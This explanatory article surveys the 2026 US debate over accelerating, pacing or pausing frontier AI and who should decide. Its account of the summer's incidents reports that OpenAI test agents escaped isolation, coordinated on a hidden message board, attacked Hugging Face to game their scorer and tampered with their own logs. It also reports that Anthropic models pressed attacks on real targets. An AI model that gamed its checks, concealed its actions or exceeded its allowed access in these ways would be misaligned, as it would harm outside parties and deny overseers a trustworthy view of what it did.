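# Accelerating or Pausing AI in the United States: The Competing Paths and Who Should Decide

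## What is being chosen, and how the dispute arose

American companies build most of the world's strongest artificial intelligence, and since 2023 Americans have argued over how fast they should develop it. Some want the country to move as quickly as it can. Others want to slow development, halt it, or have laws and public institutions ready before the next models arrive. In September 2026 the argument came to dominate debate in Washington. That summer, AI systems had broken into outside companies' computers during tests, and the heads of several leading AI firms had begun to say publicly that their industry was moving too fast. President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown.

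### The vocabulary

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the companies that build them. In March 2023 the frontier was GPT-4, an OpenAI model that people mostly used to answer questions in a chat window. By 2026 Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, was running tests in which a single model worked on one problem for up to 34 hours. A model that works this way, running programs and using websites on its own, is called an *agent*.

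*Superintelligence* is AI that exceeds human ability across most or all cognitive tasks. A single system that outperformed the best physicists, lawyers, programmers and negotiators at their own work would qualify, but a chess program that beats every grandmaster does not, because it can only play chess. Bills and official documents define superintelligence differently, and the differences matter when someone proposes to ban it.

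*Recursive self-improvement* is AI building more capable AI. A model might write the code and run the experiments for its successor, which then does the same job faster for the next model, so progress accelerates. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), dates a sharp acceleration of this kind to roughly the summer of 2026 and describes it as starting across the industry.

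*Acceleration* is the policy of building frontier AI as fast as possible and removing legal and physical obstacles, for example by repealing a reporting rule or speeding up a data center's permit. *Pacing* slows the rate at which models improve without stopping the work. A company is pacing if it finishes one model and holds back a stronger one until outside testers have examined the first. A *pause* halts the development of more capable models until stated conditions are met. An example is an agreement to train nothing stronger than today's best system until regulators have a safety test that works. A *ban* halts development with no planned end.

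The fourth position, the *institutions-first view*, is only partly about speed. People who hold it think laws, jobs, communities and democratic institutions should be ready before more powerful AI arrives and should set the terms for it. For example, they might want to keep a model that can do most office work off the market until Congress has settled what happens to office workers.

### How fast, and who decides

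People who agree on how fast AI should advance can disagree about who should decide. Trump and David Sacks both want to go fast, but Trump would leave the decision to the president. He posted on September 14 that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, according to eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026). Sacks, a technology investor who co-chairs a White House advisory council on science and technology, would leave it to the companies. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he told AI executives they can simply agree not to build superintelligence if they do not want it. House Speaker Mike Johnson also wants to keep the lead over China, but he would have Congress set the rules. He said he would bring members back to Washington to vote on AI rules if anyone had a solution ready.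 His commitment to a vote is fairly loose, since he also echoed Sacks's point that the companies do not need Congress in order to slow down, as *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) notes.

Those who want to go slower are divided in the same way. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, want Congress to pass a law enforced by prison terms. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has called for US regulation and an agreement between Washington and Beijing, according to *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown* (Gonzalez, 2026). Amodei's plan starts with a step Anthropic can take alone, giving outside evaluators employee-like access to work inside the company. Its later steps require rival firms and governments to take part.

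So Sacks and Amodei, who are far apart on speed, can both imagine companies restraining themselves, but they disagree about whether self-restraint can be enough. In his reply, Sacks assumes that the firms setting the pace can also slow it. If he is right, a demand for regulation from the leading firms looks suspicious, because they could have acted already. Amodei thinks commercial incentives push each firm to cut corners, and that some of the coordination needed to resist them is legally difficult without government support. In that case, a company that slows down alone mostly loses its place to a competitor.

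### From the pause letter to the race

That coordination problem was already visible in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked AI labs to immediately stop training any system more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They described the labs as "locked in an out-of-control race" (quoted in Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*). Bengio, a leading AI researcher, founded Mila, a research institute in Quebec. Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak were among the first 1,100 or so to sign (Kahn, 2023, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*). Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, that same year.

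No pause followed. Max Tegmark, the physicist who organized the letter, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that he had never expected it to stop the companies. He thought executives had kept going because they were in a "race to the bottom." The letter did get attention. Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) lists what came next, including more than 30,000 signatures, hearings in Congress, emergency meetings at the White House and a tougher draft of the European Union's AI law. But the institute organized the letter and has every reason to credit it, and ChatGPT's sudden popularity would probably have led to some of those hearings anyway.

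Amodei now calls for a slowdown but still thinks the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter made little sense. He argues that the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect, so researchers would have had little to study during the pause. He compares studying those models to learning human psychology from bacteria. This view is convenient for the head of a company that kept training models throughout, but it is reasonable as a judgment about laboratory research. It is a weaker objection to the letter as a whole, because the signatories wanted the labs and independent experts to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, with outside auditors to check them. That work did not require a dangerous model to examine, and the embedded evaluators Amodei proposed three years later closely resemble those auditors.

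The federal government's first response was modest. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that, among many other things, required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their safety tests. Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. In July 2025 his administration published an AI Action Plan titled *Winning the Race*. Basu summarizes the administration's approach to both models and data centers as building faster, regulating less and beating China.

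### The summer of 2026

The administration's approach met its hardest test a year later, when AI companies disclosed that models under test had entered other organizations' computers.

OpenAI's case was the largest. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the company was testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks, running them with reduced safeguards but behind controls meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI, the models got around the controls, communicated through unauthorized channels, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI says the agents obtained limited private data from Hugging Face and that OpenAI customers' data was unaffected.

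At OpenAI's request, the research groups METR and Redwood Research reviewed the agents' messages and reasoning logs. They found that 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents later took part in the attack, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) notes that earlier accounts had put the number at one or two.

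METR and Redwood concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. The test consisted of 898 problems, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 93% of the problems that the agents discussed on the message board. Early on, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answers without solving the problems, but they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained that way. METR and Redwood also concluded that the agents ran a large project to tamper with the logs of their own actions. The operation did not improve the agents' scores, and OpenAI adds that its version of the scorer never made the check they were worried about.

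OpenAI was slow to notice. One internal team had seen message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in early July did not understand what it meant. Testing resumed after a cleanup. On July 16, Hugging Face announced that someone had broken in. The next day OpenAI asked the company, as a customer, whether OpenAI's own data was safe. OpenAI did not connect the intrusion to its own agents until July 20, and it said so publicly on July 21.

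OpenAI supplied the transcripts for the outside review and asked METR and Redwood to look only at July 7 to 13. They can therefore vouch for the week of the attack, but the account of the missed signals before it and the response after it comes only from OpenAI. OpenAI has an interest in how that account sounds, though much of what it disclosed is unflattering. It called the incident a "warning shot" and delayed its frontier training runs. No law required the delay, so for a short time OpenAI did roughly what Sacks says companies can do.

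Anthropic searched its records and on July 30 disclosed three cases of its own. It found a fourth in August, after learning that its first search had missed some transcripts. All four happened in exercises built by the same outside partner. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. In one case, a model attacked a real company because the company had the same name as the fictional target. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also acknowledged a separate case that Britain's AI Security Institute had reported on August 4, in which the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reported that Meta's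 agents had intruded on an outside system as well.

Anthropic changed its explanation of its incidents. In July it called them closer to operational failures, because the models kept stating in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. By September it had rerun parts of the record with altered evidence. When Anthropic made it clearer to Mythos 5 that the targets were real, the model kept attacking and stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. The company now attributes the incidents to two faults in the models: they interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and they pursued tasks recklessly. It found no sign that agents had coordinated or tried to conceal their actions, both of which happened at OpenAI. In a simulated repeat of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models were willing about 30% of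 the time. Anthropic is unsure how well the simulation predicts real behavior.

People's views on how fast AI should advance tend to depend on which of two ways they interpret these incidents. The first is that the tests were badly run. The models had orders to attack something and fewer safeguards than the public versions, nobody was hurt, and the remedy is better isolation. Anthropic's cases support this reading up to a point, since the company believes none of them would have happened if its partner's exercises had been offline as intended. OpenAI's case does not fit it well, because the models found a way through isolation that was in place, and the monitoring was a week behind. The second reading is that containment is becoming less reliable as models improve, and that developers cannot yet count on the models to behave when it fails. Anthropic's admission that its pre-release checks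 gave no warning of behavior this severe also supports this reading.

### September: the warnings and the refusal

On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to self-improving superintelligence. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Both companies had lost prominent staff over safety before, but this time current employees publicly agreed with the criticism. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the study of how to make models do what their developers intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026).

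Four days later Amodei published his essay calling on the industry to pace itself, a phrase that AI company employees had used in an open letter in July. Altman and Musk said within hours that they agreed.

Skeptics have long suspected that such warnings are advertising, meant to make a product sound all-powerful, and Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Trump's allies in venture capital suspected an attempt at *regulatory capture*, in which an industry's leading firms shape the rules to protect themselves from competitors. These suspicions are fair grounds for discounting what a chief executive says, and Amodei promises that the leading companies would lose no commercial advantage under coordinated pacing. They are weaker grounds for discounting what was said by Coxon, who had just given up his job, or Hubinger, whose remark embarrassed his employer.

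Trump answered on September 13, at his golf resort in Ireland. He said there could be guardrails but named none, and he blamed the warnings on unidentified "negative forces" who were raising "things that won't happen." He said the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins." Superville and Tang also report that he thinks winning would itself help deal with the risks. In early August, his administration had introduced a security review of advanced models before release, but the review is voluntary, and industry observers cited by eNCA doubted that it had much force.

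When Congress returned on September 14, both parties were divided over AI, and the House had four working days left before members went home to campaign. Johnson warned that an emergency session would lose the race to China, but Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, said Congress should act to slow development but did not say how. Sanders wanted a pause, while other Democrats preferred safety reviews or mandatory reporting of catastrophic risks. Basu thought agreement on federal regulation was almost unimaginable before early 2029, whichever party won the midterms.

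The institutions-first view was the hardest of the four to attribute to a named person that month. Mike Rogers, the Republican nominee for the Senate in Michigan and a Trump ally, came close when he said development must slow so that government could catch up. Barack Obama came close in a different way, urging Democrats to offer plans for safety, for children and for places that would lose jobs. He did not say in those remarks how fast AI development should go.

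| Position on speed | Main holders | What they would do next |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | Donald Trump, David Sacks; Mike Johnson, with some guardrails | Keep building and stay ahead of China. Sacks would leave any slowing to the companies; Johnson wants a summit with their leaders first. |
| Pacing | Dario Amodei, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk in agreement | Place outside evaluators inside the companies, agree on limits to the rate of progress, and seek an understanding with China. |
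| Pause or ban | Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar | Pass a law that pauses advanced development and bans superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for violators. |
| Institutions first | No single leader; Mike Rogers and Barack Obama each make part of the case | Give government time to catch up, and settle plans for safety, children and lost jobs before more powerful models arrive. |

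## The case for building as fast as possible

Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" summarized an argument his administration had published fourteen months earlier. *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) compares AI to the space race and predicts that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain the most economically and militarily. Sacks and Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, signed the plan.

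Besides citing rivalry with China, people who favor moving fast argue that delay holds back cures and growth, that society learns to handle a technology by using it, and that rules meant to slow AI would protect the companies that already dominate it. These arguments do not depend on one another, and some are much stronger than others.

### AI and national power

The national-power argument has three premises. AI will strengthen nearly everything a state relies on, including its factories, intelligence agencies and weapons. Countries that fall behind will depend on someone else's technology, which will leave them open to coercion. And the United States is ahead but could lose its lead. Proponents conclude that Washington should remove whatever slows American companies down.

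American Global Strategies' *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China* gives the fullest version of this case. The firm is a consultancy cofounded by Robert O'Brien, a national security adviser in Trump's first term. It expects AI to matter more than nuclear weapons did, because AI is useful in every sector at once. It argues that a commander who can combine satellite, sensor and public data faster than the enemy has a decisive advantage, and that American forces remain badly exposed to the cheap drones China is mass-producing. The firm also warns that US intelligence agencies will miss threats if American rules restrict the data that models can learn from and Chinese rules do not.

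Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, made the same case to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said America "must win the global AI competition" for the sake of its security and prosperity. He wants the world's AI to run on American technology, American buyers to get the best chips first, and open models to flourish. Wider use of American technology and open models would also sell a lot of Nvidia chips. Senators of both parties had called him in over the possible diversion of Nvidia's chips to China, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026). Huang said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them, but he admitted that until recently he had not seen the company's place in geopolitics clearly enough.

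The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, a South Carolina Republican, was as sure as Huang that America is in a race it has to win. Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, records him saying that any door through which advanced chips reach China "must be slammed shut." But American Global Strategies thinks export controls on general-purpose AI technology may already have outlived their usefulness. So people who accept the national-power argument can still disagree about whether selling to China helps or hurts America.

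A bigger problem with the argument is that its supporters disagree about what winning means. Joe Guy, a senior homeland security official under Trump, argues in *America's AI strategy must be built to win* (2026) that the contest will be decided by whose technology the world builds on, and that who has the most advanced system at a given moment is an incomplete measure. He fears that American companies will offer excellent, expensive models while Chinese companies offer good, cheap ones that anyone can download and adapt. If he is right, the remedy is cheaper and more open American models, and training the next frontier model a few months sooner would help little. The national-power argument therefore works better against heavy regulation of the whole industry than against slower development of the most advanced models, and its strength also depends heavily on how close behind China is.

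### What the Action Plan does

The administration turned this argument into a plan with more than 90 recommended federal actions, according to the White House's *White House Unveils America's AI Action Plan* (2025). Agencies carry out the plan under their existing powers, and a later president could drop it, so American Global Strategies wants Congress to write it into law.

Much of the plan is deregulation. The White House budget office would work with every agency to find rules that hinder AI, then revise or repeal them. The plan also calls for a review of the Federal Trade Commission's investigations from the Biden years to ensure that none rests on a theory of liability that would "unduly burden AI innovation." Agencies that fund AI projects would consider how heavily a state regulates AI before funding projects there.

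For data centers, the plan recommends exemptions from detailed environmental review, sites on federal land, and faster connection of new power sources such as nuclear and geothermal plants. It would also keep existing power plants from closing early. The Commerce Department would help sell complete packages of American chips, models and software to allies. The government would also tighten export controls on rivals, partly by using location-checking features built into advanced chips.

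The plan addresses some of AI's risks. It acknowledges that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and it recommends research on that problem. It also wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office, to test whether frontier models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make weapons. To reduce biological risks, it would require federally funded research institutions to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their orders and customers, and the government would enforce the rule instead of trusting institutions to comply. The plan proposes nothing that strict for the companies building frontier models.

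Trump signed three executive orders alongside the plan. One aimed to speed up permits for data centers, although Reason Foundation's *A look at the White House’s pro-innovation artificial intelligence ‘action plan’* found its likely effect on construction unclear. Another created the program to sell AI packages to allies, and the third directed agencies to avoid buying models with what the administration considers ideological bias. That November, Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department effort to apply AI to science, and in December he signed another directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

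Kratsios promoted the export program at a summit in India in February 2026. He announced new financing for buyers, including a fund at the World Bank, as well as a branch of the Peace Corps that would send volunteers to help countries use American AI. According to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he also called for rejecting global governance of AI, arguing that adoption would suffer under "bureaucracies and centralized control."

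By the summer the administration was less consistent in favoring acceleration. Trump signed an order setting up voluntary evaluations of frontier models and early government access to them, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. The White House also asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6, after a similar directive had forced Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) quotes Sacks's objection that Trump had been right to favor innovation and that "we deviate from that strategy at our peril." Sacks, who had helped commit the government to acceleration, had left his post as Trump's AI adviser by then.

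### What delay would withhold

Another argument for speed, which doesn't depend on competition with China, is that delay harms people, even if nobody can name them. AI already does valuable things, more capable models will do more of them, and people who are sick or poor now cannot wait. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made one of the harshest versions of this argument in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), where he wrote that it is a form of murder when people die because AI that could have saved them was held back.

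Some of the best evidence comes from medical diagnosis. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes a study that the company published in *Science* on October 22, 2026. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for the physicians, who had reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

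Those are large gaps, and the emergency cases matter more for ordinary care, since few patients have the kind of illness that is written up in a medical journal. But Microsoft was testing its own product, the patients were simulated, and the very hard cases would normally go to specialists. The study is good evidence that AI can diagnose well, though it does not measure whether patients recover more often when doctors use it.

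Mathematics offers a cleaner test, because whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on who benefits from it. In November 2026 AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The result's value outside mathematics is hard to judge, but it shows that AI can now help settle questions that experts had failed to answer for generations.

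Claims about the whole economy are much vaguer. American Global Strategies expects productivity gains that "could unlock trillions of dollars in new economic value" over time, but it gives no date or method for the figure. The Action Plan promises that AI will complement American workers instead of replacing them, but it also directs federal agencies to study whether AI is displacing them. Without an estimate behind them, promises of growth can't be used to calculate how much a six-month delay would cost.

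In *Senator Sanders’ Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues*, Juan Londoño (2026), a policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, applies the argument directly to a pause. His best example is research that Sanders had cited as a danger, in which Stanford scientists used AI to help create new viruses. Londoño points out that these viruses attack bacteria, and that they quickly overcame bacteria that had evolved resistance to a natural virus. They might one day treat infections that drugs no longer cure. Londoño is right about that result, but it doesn't really contradict Sanders, who is worried about what else the same ability could make. The Action Plan calls for compulsory screening of DNA orders for the same reason.

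Londoño also says that a pause would end a surge in young people starting businesses and keep governments from improving their services. This overstates the harm, because a halt to training more capable models would leave today's models in use, and most of his examples rely on existing models. The Action Plan likewise says that slow adoption by large organizations is now more of a bottleneck than the supply of models, with health care among the slowest sectors. Hospitals could spend a pause learning to use the diagnostic systems they already have. A pause would withhold only what the next models could do and current ones cannot. That could still be a great deal, and weighing it against the risks of going ahead is a separate problem.

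### Learning by building

Trump has said the dangers "won't happen." The title of a September essay by Jennifer Huddleston, also at Cato, sounds similar, but *No, AI Is Not About to End the World* (Huddleston, 2026) makes the more careful claim that people have found ways to balance the risks without shutting down innovation. If she is right, someone still has to manage the dangers, which would be unnecessary if they were imaginary.

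The careful version of the case is that nobody can write good rules for a technology they have not seen at work. Problems show up in use, where developers can find and fix them. On this view, a pause cuts off that experience without making anyone safer, so it is better to keep building and correct mistakes as they appear. Koopman and Frazier (2026), of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favors rapid technological progress, write that people can design institutions only for technology they understand, and that they come to understand it by building and deploying it.

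Koopman and Frazier add that the people predicting catastrophe have been wrong six times. That record is a reason to trust the forecasters less, but it provides little evidence about the current models because the earlier predictions were about weaker ones.

Trump has also used AI's danger as a reason for speed. CBS News reported that at the launch of the Action Plan in July 2025, he said AI's "daunting power" was no reason to retreat and made it more important that America pioneer it "first and best." This is a better argument than denying the danger. But being first helps only if the country can control what it has built, and the summer's incidents cast some doubt on that.

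Londoño attributes the Anthropic and Meta incidents to human error, since the testers had given the models internet access by mistake. He takes OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face more seriously, but says it exposed weaknesses that defenders had not thought of and can now fix. He argues that attackers can make up for weaker models with more people, so defenders need the strongest models to stay ahead, and that a pause would let attackers catch up.

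His point about defenders is good, but it supports giving them new models early more than selling those models to everyone on the same day. His reading of the Anthropic cases has held up less well. He wrote in August and relied on Anthropic's first explanation. In September, the company revised that explanation to blame the models' behavior as well as the faulty setup.

Learning from mistakes also requires noticing them, and OpenAI was slow to recognize its own agents' attack. No one was hurt, so there was time to learn. The case for adapting is strong for errors of that size, but much weaker if a first serious failure could do irreversible damage.

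Some opponents of a pause take the risks seriously. In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht argues that even readers who care mainly about preventing a catastrophe should oppose a pause, because the versions most likely to become policy would set safety back.

### Rules that protect the leaders

The regulatory-capture argument holds that rules presented as a slowdown for everyone would mostly slow the leading companies' competitors. Much of the cost of complying is the same for a company of ten people as for one of ten thousand. Large firms can absorb that cost and can also afford to help write the rules.

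Sacks has pressed this point for more than a year. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that was hurting startups (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). After Amodei's September essay, he told the leading companies to stop pretending they needed antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel." He also said METR, the kind of outside evaluator Amodei wants inside AI companies, was too entangled with Anthropic's investors and staff to be independent. Both remarks appear in The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a column by Erick Erickson, who says Anthropic's model Claude wrote most of it.

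Trump's allies are not the only people suspicious of the companies. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and look forward to "real leadership" arriving in Washington.

Some evidence supports the premise about costs. Truth on the Market's *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* (2026) cites the comprehensive data privacy laws that more than 20 states have passed, which differ from one another. Smaller firms have fewer sales over which to spread the cost of complying with all of them. But those laws apply to many businesses besides the leading AI companies. Whether an AI safety rule would also weigh more heavily on smaller firms depends on which companies it covers.

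Many of these rules cover only the largest developers. California's frontier AI law, signed in September 2025, places its heaviest duties on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model using computing power above a very high threshold. A startup with ten engineers falls far below both thresholds. Basu notes that Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar want to require companies to test for catastrophic risks and report them. That would cost OpenAI little but could cost a small developer a lot, unless the final law has a similar threshold.

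If companies needed a government license to train or release a model, a challenger approaching the frontier would have to pay for lawyers and wait for an answer while the leaders kept selling models they had already cleared. *The Daily Wire*'s *Bernie Sanders’s AI Pause Grants Big Tech Its Wildest Dreams* compares Sanders's pause to India's "License Raj," the decades in which Indian companies needed government permits to operate and big business gained an advantage from knowing how to get them. The article still accepts guardrails for the largest frontier models, so its objection is to the breadth of the proposal.

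A pause could protect the leading companies or hurt them, depending on which companies it stopped. If the law only barred going beyond today's best model, smaller companies could keep training until they caught up, and the leaders would lose their advantage. The leaders would gain if the law also stopped companies that were still behind. Amodei's pacing proposal is easier to criticize as regulatory capture, because he promises that the leading firms would lose no commercial advantage under it.

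Open-weight developers cannot recall a model or monitor its use once people have downloaded it. A rule that required developers to withdraw dangerous models or monitor their users would therefore be very hard for open-weight companies of any size to obey, so a size threshold would not solve the problem. But testing a model before release is no harder for them than for other developers.

Sacks has mocked Amodei's proposals as a "DMV for AI," a reference to the state driver's license offices known for their long lines. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, replies that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. That is a fair answer to the fear that rules will kill innovation, but it does less to answer the fear that they will concentrate the industry in a few companies, since aviation is safe and profitable and two companies still build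 most of the world's large airliners.

The other side's motives deserve the same scrutiny. Sacks invests in technology companies, and Nvidia earns more when everyone builds faster. *Jensen Huang faces Congress behind closed doors and under oath* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that *The New York Times* found a dozen ties between the Trump family and Nvidia. Since nearly everyone in the argument has money at stake, it makes more sense to judge each rule by whom it covers than by who supports it.

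### Why companies say they cannot slow down alone

Sacks and Johnson say that worried companies can slow themselves down, and Sacks adds that they should not use the federal government to slow their competitors.

The companies reply that they are in a *prisoner's dilemma*, the comparison made in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Suppose two firms would each prefer that both go slowly rather than both race. Racing wins a firm customers if its rival slows down and keeps it from losing customers if its rival races, so both race and end up with the outcome neither wanted. An agreement they can check, or a rule that binds them both, would let both slow down.

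In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026). They were asking for the ability to slow down later, which is less than Sacks's reply suggests. After the Hugging Face attack, Altman said the industry might have to pace development to give society time to "harden" against what the new models could do.

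Sacks could reasonably point out that OpenAI halted its own training after the attack, without any law or agreement, and is still one of the leading companies. He could also argue that executives who say the danger is extreme should be willing to lose some customers over it. The companies would answer that the danger is no smaller if a careful firm falls behind and a careless one takes its place. That belief serves their interests, but it is probably true when rivals are only a few months apart. A short halt by one firm does not show that it could hold back for a year.

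Sacks's two complaints are also hard to reconcile. He tells the companies to slow down on their own, but calls them a cartel when they propose to do it together. He has a legal point, because competitors who agree to limit output can violate antitrust law, and Amodei himself wants the government to mediate such talks or at least make them possible. But ruling out both legislation and coordination leaves only companies slowing down individually, which hurts them the most and is the easiest kind of restraint for competitors to exploit.

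The White House has since moved some way toward coordination. In October, it and several leading companies released a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities." In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londoño (2026) largely welcomes it as a path to an industry standard for self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves important questions open. A voluntary commitment can help companies that want to slow down together, but it does little about a company that decides to leave. After the November elections, Londoño (2026) also considered legislation in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*. He notes that members of the incoming Congress want heavy regulation and that any bill must survive Trump's veto, and he hopes the combination will produce a light-touch law.

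## The case for slowing the pace without stopping

Since July 2026, some leaders of frontier AI companies have asked for shared limits on how fast models improve, with outsiders checking that each company complies. They want these limits to be firmer than voluntary commitments, but they still want development to continue.

### The July letter

Employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" on July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress," and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. One of their main worries was recursive self-improvement.

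Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said the signatories he had talked to did not want a pause. He said they hoped a third party would support them if they ever had to slow down (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatures on the first day. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) reported 1,273 two days later, and by August 2 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) cited 1,324. Besides Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, the signatories included Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI cofounder who now runs a rival company.

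Signing required little of these people, because the statement set no limit on their own work. OpenAI endorsed it as a company but said only that the world would need pacing "at some point in the future," in a passage quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Anthropic had already gone further. On June 4 it became the first frontier company to call for a globally coordinated way to pause, Axios reported, and it disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code.

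### How Amodei changed his mind

That same month, Amodei was not yet asking anyone to slow down. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to airplanes and proposed regulating them similarly. Independent testers would examine each powerful model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block the release of a model that failed. He thought stricter measures might become necessary "perhaps relatively soon" but did not want to call for them before the evidence supported them.

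By September, Amodei thought the summer's faster progress and the Hugging Face attack had provided the evidence. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Nobody can check that forecast yet, and it comes from an executive with a business interest in AI. His claim about speed has better support. AP (2026) reported that an October review by METR, which had unusually deep access to Anthropic's research, found the company was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

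Amodei thinks extra time would have been wasted in 2023 but would be useful now. Today's models can deceive, cheat and attack, he argues, so researchers can study those behaviors directly and test remedies. Anthropic, for example, revised its explanation of its own incidents after experimenting on the models involved. Amodei believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure.

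But the argument does not establish when to slow down, because stronger models will probably be even more informative to study. In 2028 someone could dismiss the models of 2026 as bacteria. Amodei's case for slowing now depends on the danger he sees in the next few models, so people who doubt that danger have little reason to accept his timing.

His September plan has three steps, which he says companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

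- *Embedded evaluators.* Each frontier company gives an outside team ongoing, employee-like access. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents, and helps assess how the company trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compares this to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors inside a bank.
- *Coordination among democracies.* Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where antitrust law stands in the way.
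- *Global coordination.* The United States and its allies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators at once, but only the two kinds of coordination would actually slow the industry.

### From a plan to a law

Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined possible legislation built on five principles. Developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside tests and audits, and host embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to keep AI from taking over the whole job of building its successors, and it would pace the frontier as a whole. The government would have the power to block risky training, a large change from June, when Amodei wanted the government to be able to block a finished model's release.

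The speed limit is the most concrete part of Amodei's proposal. He suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If a company finished such a model on March 1, a 90-day wait would let its staff test the model immediately but not use it to build a successor until May 30. Older models could presumably keep helping during that time, so the wait would slow the feedback loop without stopping research. How much it would slow progress depends on how much the new model would have contributed. Four 90-day waits add up to about a year, the low end of the time Amodei says he wants.

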